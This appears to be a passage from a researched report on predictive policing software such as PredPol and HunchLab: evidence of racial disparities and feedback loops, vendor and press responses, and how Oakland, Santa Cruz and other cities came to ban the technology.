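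Prediction boxes are much smaller than block groups, so the journalists also examined individual blocks in 135 block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 89 of them, the targeted blocks had even higher concentrations of Black and Latino residents than the block group as a whole. But the overall relationship was modest, with a median correlation between a block group's predictions and its population of 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the trend, in some cases because the software had flagged shopping-centre car parks in affluent white areas.

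The Markup's findings are strong evidence that PredPol's predictions were distributed unequally, including for crimes that victims usually report. They don't show that the predictions were distributed more unequally than crime was, because The Markup had no independent measure of crime like the drug survey used for Oakland.

The evidence on feedback is even weaker. Nearly every department refused to disclose when officers had visited the boxes. In Plainfield, New Jersey, one of the few that gave any data, officers responded to fewer than 2% of the predictions, according to records that may be incomplete. The Markup found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests in the departments that supplied arrest data. The software cannot create a feedback loop if officers ignore it, and some departments told the journalists it was of little use.

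MacDonald called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". MacDonald said that Jacksonville had accidentally created too many shifts, and that the files for at least 20 departments included test reports generated after those departments had stopped using the software. The journalists had already removed predictions from outside the dates when departments said they were customers, and they kept Jacksonville's predictions because the police there had received them. As for the disparities, MacDonald said some areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime.

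PredPol already had reason to expect disparities. In 2018, a team led by one of its founders estimated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers also found a way to reduce the gap, though it made the algorithm somewhat less accurate. MacDonald told The Markup that the company had not adopted the change because it would have reduced protection for the areas where residents suffer the most crime.

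That answer holds only if patrols mainly protect the people who live in the areas they visit. At the Sweet Union Apartments, a public housing complex in Jacksonville, PredPol predicted an assault about five times a day. Over the period those predictions covered, police made 31 arrests there, four of them for assault or domestic violence and most of the rest for outstanding warrants or drug possession. Nobody knows whether the predictions brought the officers there. Even so, the case shows a limit of PredPol's policy of leaving drug offences out of its forecasts. The policy keeps drug arrests from influencing the next forecast, but it doesn't stop officers from making them in the predicted areas.

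### Vendors who changed the software

Some competitors accepted more of the criticism. In The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020), Robert Cheetham, chief executive of Azavea, the company behind the place-based system HunchLab, said it was important to recognize the bias in police data. HunchLab spaced out its predictions so that patrols would not concentrate on one neighbourhood. According to Ferguson, it could also give minor crimes less weight and recommend less deterrence-based policing for them, to avoid unnecessary contact between police and residents.

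Spreading patrols out should weaken a feedback loop, as the later simulations by She and colleagues suggest, but it can't recover crimes that nobody recorded.

HunchLab's data would also have made a more precise correction difficult. The Brennan Center (2021), a law and policy institute in New York, reports that the fields Azavea required from the city's police were the type, place and time of each crime, a complaint number and the date of the last update. None of these fields shows whether a resident reported the crime or an officer discovered it, and the correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed requires this information. Azavea sold HunchLab in 2018 to ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection company now called SoundThinking, which later also took over Geolitica's clients.

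CivicScape, a newer vendor, published a version of its source code and pledged not to predict drug crimes. Lum and Isaac reported in The Appeal that the company considered the bias in drug-crime records too difficult to remove by modelling. The pledge goes further than PredPol's advice to its customers, but it leaves open whether records of other crimes have the same problem.

### The case for careful use

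Today's defenders mostly argue that the alternative is no better. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) that "the comparison point is not no policing". Sergeants have always sent extra officers to places they believed were prone to crime, Ratcliffe said, and their guesses were also biased and much harder to inspect. This is a good reply to anyone who would hand the decision back to sergeants, but it does not answer people who want fewer patrols in those places.

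The argument also depends on the software bringing some benefit, and the evidence for that is limited. In the Los Angeles trial, patrols reduced crime by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but Brantingham and colleagues conceded that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. In an experiment that Ratcliffe helped run in Philadelphia, marked police cars in predicted areas cut property crime by 31%, which amounted to three crimes in three months across three patrolled areas. Youngsub Lee of University College London told the same workshop about a review of 161 studies, of which only six were randomized field tests. Their results ranged from no effect to a moderate one, and Lee did not think the evidence was strong enough yet to outweigh the concerns.

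Jillian Snider is slightly more favourable to predictive policing, and classes it as "adopt with caution" in *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026 by the R Street Institute, a think tank that supports free markets and limited government. Snider accepts Lum and Isaac's argument about police data and describes the feedback loop as a danger, but treats both as reasons for transparency and regular audits rather than for giving up the technology.

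Snider is more critical of commercial products, citing a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, which found that they almost never matched a reported crime. The department's records show officers responding to few of the predictions, so it would be hard to believe a vendor who answered that patrols had prevented the crimes.

Snider prefers risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features of a place such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. Anyone can inspect the model, and a city can respond by fixing a vacant building instead of sending a patrol. However, analysts normally work out which features matter by comparing them with recorded crime, so skewed records affect this method too.

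The audits Snider recommends have a similar problem. An auditor who had checked the Oakland forecasts against Oakland's police records would have found them fairly accurate, because the forecasts and the records have the same skew. To detect that skew, the auditor would need a measure of crime that does not come from the police, such as the drug-use survey in Oakland or the victim survey in Bogotá. Few cities have a survey detailed enough to check a forecast for a single block.

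## Did the argument change press coverage, campaigns and city decisions?

Civil rights groups were already campaigning against predictive policing when Lum and Isaac published their article in October 2016. On 31 August that year, seventeen organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the NAACP, had issued a joint statement about biased products and secretive vendors (Common Dreams, 2016). *Was It Racist?*, a 2020 article in the Santa Cruz weekly Good Times, reported that a former mayor who once worked for PredPol recalled hearing around 2014 about possible racial bias in the company's data.

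City officials who later worried about biased police data could therefore have got the idea elsewhere. Better evidence of HRDAG's influence would be a decision made after the study and attributed to it by an official or in a document.

### The press

HRDAG's *2016 Press room* (2016) lists the first coverage. On 28 September, *Science* quoted Isaac as saying that the software really predicts "where the next recorded police observations are going to occur". Mic and the blog Boing Boing wrote about the article on 9 October. Lum and Isaac had given reporters two contrasting maps of a real city and a simple ratio, which are easier to write a story about than a joint statement.

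Some reporters misstated the findings. Mic made clear that Oakland was not using PredPol, but it named the National Crime Victimization Survey as the source of the drug-use map. That survey asks people about crimes they have suffered, so it would do little to locate drug users. Mic also wrote that white people use illicit drugs at higher rates than minorities, while Lum and Isaac had estimated roughly equal rates.

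Oakland North reported that the algorithm "could double police presence in Black neighborhoods". Lum and Isaac had compared Black residents with white residents, not future patrols with existing ones, so their result does not show that police presence would double. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, described the first experiment as a feedback loop, although its simulated patrols added no records to the data.

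Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* was more careful. It covered a talk Lum gave in Boston in February 2017, named the right survey, and presented the loop as conditional, arising "if" police find more crime where they patrol more. It also explained that Lum meant bias in the statistical sense, which can produce unfair policing even if nobody intends it. Lum told the magazine that police would do better with pins on a map, because everyone can see what the pins represent, while an algorithm makes the choice of target look more legitimate than it is.

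The study reached a larger audience through Bärí Williams, an Oakland parent who wrote about it in the *New York Times* in 2017. Williams reported correctly that the police would have sent officers mostly to poorer, minority neighbourhoods if they had used their 2010 drug records to forecast crime. The essay then described an imagined scene in which Williams's son was treated as a suspect on the way to the barber, as though the forecasts were already in use. Andrew Ferguson, replying in The Appeal, called this "slightly misleading" but thought imprecise articles could do some good, because companies respond to public fear.

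Oakland never put PredPol into use, but some later reference works state that it did. Eticas Foundation's *Predictive Policing Oakland, California* says that Oakland's police "implemented" the software in 2015 to predict drug crimes. AI Incident Database's *PredPol* page lists the department as a deployer in an incident dated November 2015. Anyone relying on these entries would think that Lum and Isaac had measured harm to Oakland residents, when they had simulated what would happen if the police used the software.

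HRDAG can't fairly be blamed for press reports that didn't say the scenario was hypothetical, because its own summary includes the words "If this algorithm actually had been used". The Markup (2021) did make this clear, calling the study "seminal" but telling readers that it "did not involve actual predictions".

### The purchase Oakland dropped

Sources disagree about when and why Oakland gave up on PredPol. Tim Birch, the police department's head of research and planning, gave the fullest account to Motherboard in December 2016. He discovered the software at a conference in the autumn of 2014, and in January 2015 persuaded Mayor Libby Schaaf to set aside $150,000 for it over two years. Paul Figueroa, then the assistant chief, objected that it could bring disproportionate scrutiny to certain neighbourhoods and damage residents' trust. By April 2015 Birch had come to agree and withdrew the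 request.

Oakland kept money for predictive policing software in its budget after Oakland Privacy, a citizens' group, asked the council to remove it in June 2015. Lum and Isaac later wrote that the city had approved $158,400 for 2015 to 2017, and Oakland North found $75,000 for the software in the 2016–17 budget. In November 2016, Brian Hofer of the Privacy Advisory Commission told Oakland North that the city was at a standstill over whether to buy it. Oakland Privacy's *PredPol Software Purchase Canceled* (2017), which appeared after Birch's interview, announced that the police had dropped a planned purchase.

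These accounts are compatible if the police department lost interest in April 2015 and the city left the money unspent. The April date depends on Birch's memory in an interview two months after the study came out. Mic reported in October 2016 that Schaaf had "repeatedly sought" the funding, so the mayor's office may have stayed interested longer than the police.

Lum and Isaac's account in The Appeal is harder to reconcile with the others. Citing Motherboard, they wrote that Oakland's police had cancelled a contract after an internal committee found no credible evidence that PredPol reduces crime. Motherboard's article mentions neither the committee nor an Oakland contract. It does report that police in neighbouring Richmond ended a contract because they saw no measurable effect on crime, so Lum and Isaac may have confused the two cities.

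They also wrote that studies such as theirs had substantiated the department's concern about minority neighbourhoods. That claim is modest and fair, but if Birch's date is right, the police had acted on the concern about eighteen months before the study appeared. The publicity may have discouraged the city from reviving the purchase, though nobody involved has said so on record.

### Oakland's ban in 2021

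Oakland banned predictive policing after the study, and the officials who decided on the ban used the feedback-loop argument. Hofer proposed the ban to the city's Privacy Advisory Commission in the summer of 2020. According to the July minutes in the commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2020), many people at the meeting worried that the software sends police back to the same over-policed neighbourhoods and becomes a "self-fulfilled prophesy". A deputy police chief feared that a ban might also cover Ceasefire, a programme that uses data to find the people most likely to be involved in violence. The deputy chief credited Ceasefire with reducing violent crime.

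The commissioners' papers for the August meeting included an article from the technology site Digital Trends. It described research on runaway feedback loops and quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the researchers behind the urn model. That research built directly on Lum and Isaac's Oakland study and used their code and data, but neither the article nor the minutes mention HRDAG, Lum or Isaac.

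The article also discussed *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, a 2019 study from New York University's AI Now Institute that often comes up in these debates. Its researchers examined police departments with records of unlawful or racially biased practices, including those in Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County, Arizona. According to The Markup's summary, they warned that software built on data from the periods when these practices occurred could inherit the problems. In the most extreme case, a police database might include arrests based on planted evidence.

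The AI Now researchers' argument overlaps with Lum and Isaac's, so it is hard to tell which one influenced a city. The main difference is that the AI Now researchers focused on misconduct, while Lum and Isaac's argument holds even if every officer is honest and every record is accurate, as long as police look harder for crime in some places than in others.

Before the council voted, seventeen groups sent it a letter, EFF's *Community Support for the Privacy Advisory Commission's Proposed Amendments* (2020). They explained the feedback loop and wrote that it was part of the commission's reason for recommending a ban. They cited local news reports about weak results and a magazine article about mathematicians boycotting police work as evidence on predictive policing, but did not cite HRDAG.

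Oakland City Council passed the ban unanimously in January 2021. The council stated in the recitals to its *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* that "several studies" had shown that predictive policing tools perpetuate systemic racism and lead to "disparate arrest rates", but did not name the studies. If the council had the Oakland study in mind, it overstated the findings, since Lum and Isaac simulated patrols and did not measure effects on arrests. The council also described predictive policing as using arrest data, although PredPol had denied for years that it did so.

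The most plausible link between the study and the ban is Hofer. In November 2016, Oakland North interviewed Hofer for its article about the study, and Hofer's comments described the feedback loop. By 2020 Hofer was the ban's main sponsor and led Secure Justice, one of the groups that signed the letter. Hofer therefore very probably knew the study. But Hofer already opposed PredPol in 2016, partly because there was so little evidence that it worked, and might have proposed the ban without the study.

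The ordinance covers software that makes predictions about places or people but exempts programs that only map past crime, such as heat maps. The commission added this exemption while reviewing the text with the police department. The feedback-loop argument gives the exemption little support. If officers patrol wherever a heat map is darkest, the crime they find will darken the next map. In Semsar and colleagues' Baltimore simulations, conventional maps often increased inequality too, though less often than PredPol. Lum's preference for pins on a map is a better defence of the exemption, because residents can at least see what a heat map is based on.

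### Santa Cruz

Santa Cruz, where PredPol has its headquarters, was the first American city to ban predictive policing. The council voted unanimously for the ban on 23 June 2020 (Los Angeles Times, *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*), and a final vote was due on 11 August (GCN, 2020).

The police had stopped using the software by then, though accounts differ on how. The Los Angeles Times reported that Andy Mills put a moratorium on it after becoming police chief in 2017. But Mills had told Good Times in 2018 that it was part of the department's neighbourhood policing. A sergeant remembered that many officers had given up on the software before Mills arrived because they did not think it worked. The study does not come up in any of these accounts.

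Mayor Justin Cummings proposed the ban after taking part in the local ACLU chapter's 2019 panel on surveillance, according to Oakland Privacy's *First Municipal Ban on Predictive Policing in Santa Cruz*. The vote came a month after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, when many cities were reconsidering how they policed. Nearly 400 residents signed an ACLU petition for the ban, and the ACLU's Matt Cagle heard nobody speak against it.

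Cummings and Cagle each made part of HRDAG's argument. Cummings told Good Times that biased policing puts biased data into the algorithm, which then produces biased results. Cagle told the Los Angeles Times that the software "replicates and supercharges bias" by sending police back to places they have policed before. Mills complained instead that police had used the forecasts purely for enforcement, which brought them into conflict with residents.

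Good Times first told its readers about the Oakland study in an article published the week after the vote, and misdated the study to 2015. It also judged the case against predictive policing "thinner on hard data than expected" and complained that critics often confused PredPol with person-based systems. KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* put Cummings's reasoning next to a quotation from *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*. Cummings's starting point, "If policing itself is biased", is closer to that study than to Lum and Isaac's.

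The *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020) lets the council make an exception to the ban if it finds that predictive software is supported by peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and "will not perpetuate bias". *ACLU Calls on Mayor Cummings to Reject Attempts to Water Down Surveillance*, which the ACLU of Northern California issued before a public meeting on 3 June, had asked for a total ban.

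PredPol supported the ordinance. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, was confident that the software already met the conditions and told Good Times that the measure was not really a ban. Cagle called it "ironclad". Both readings were possible because the ordinance does not explain how the council should test for bias. Comparing forecasts with police records would not be enough, since the two are skewed in the same way.

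Techwire's *City Is First in Nation to Ban Police Predictive Technology* quoted the June text as requiring validation of both the technology and "the data that informs the technology". The text now in the city's code mentions only the technology. Lum and Isaac thought PredPol's algorithm learned its data correctly and objected to the data itself, so the missing phrase was the one closest to their objection. A council could still reject skewed data under the separate condition about perpetuating bias.

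### Los Angeles, New Orleans and quieter exits

Los Angeles, where PredPol began, stopped using it in April 2020. Police chief Michel Moore blamed the cost, as the pandemic was straining the city's budget. In 2019, an inspector general's review had failed to establish whether the programme reduced crime, and local activists had campaigned against it for years. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, the decision followed "national criticism about racial bias" as well as local resistance. Ferguson told KQED that public pressure had made it "an easy decision to just pull the plug". That is a reasonable reading, since a department is more likely to cut an unpopular programme. The Oakland study was part of the national criticism, but Moore did not cite it as a reason for the decision.

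New Orleans banned predictive policing in December 2020, in an ordinance that also prohibited facial recognition, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* had examined New Orleans among other cities, so the council had research on its own city available as well as the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's simulation of Oakland. Pittsburgh had suspended its programme in June 2020 over concerns about racial bias.

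Most of the other departments on NACDL's list stopped using predictive policing for practical reasons. Mountain View, California, spent more than $60,000 on it between 2013 and 2018 and got mixed results. Palo Alto dropped PredPol after three years because it "didn't get any value of it", and police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, learned nothing new from it. These departments might have stopped even if nobody had raised concerns about bias.

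Hagerstown, Maryland, is a partial exception. Its police commissioned a study of their $15,000-a-year software, which found that the software was ineffective and that crimes reported at a police station distorted its predictions. Presumably the records listed the station as the place where those crimes had happened. This was a small and harmless version of the problem Lum and Isaac had described. The police cancelled the software in 2018.

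### Campaign groups and European law

NACDL has the clearest documented connection to HRDAG. Its task force on data-driven policing held a call with Lum on 29 March 2018 while gathering evidence for a major advocacy report. The task force also heard from MacDonald and many researchers and activists. Lum therefore had direct access to the people preparing the report, but the call doesn't show how much she influenced it.

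The ACLU and EFF already supported the cause, having signed the August 2016 statement, but the study gave them a concrete example. EFF's Adam Schwartz used Mic's report on it to argue that police should hold off on new systems until researchers had studied them further. The ACLU has also made the argument in its own words, warning that biased decisions by officers become data points and that "contaminated data" will produce "polluted predictions". By the time of the Oakland letter in 2020, campaigners were explaining the feedback loop as common knowledge, without citing anyone, so it is hard to tell where they got it.

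European lawmakers chose a narrower ban than the Californian cities. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Lawmakers justified the ban by citing the presumption of innocence, the principle that the authorities should judge people by what they have done. That objection would hold even if the data were perfect, so it does not depend on skewed records or feedback loops. Neither the objection nor the ban applies to software that only ranks places, such as the algorithm that Lum and Isaac tested.
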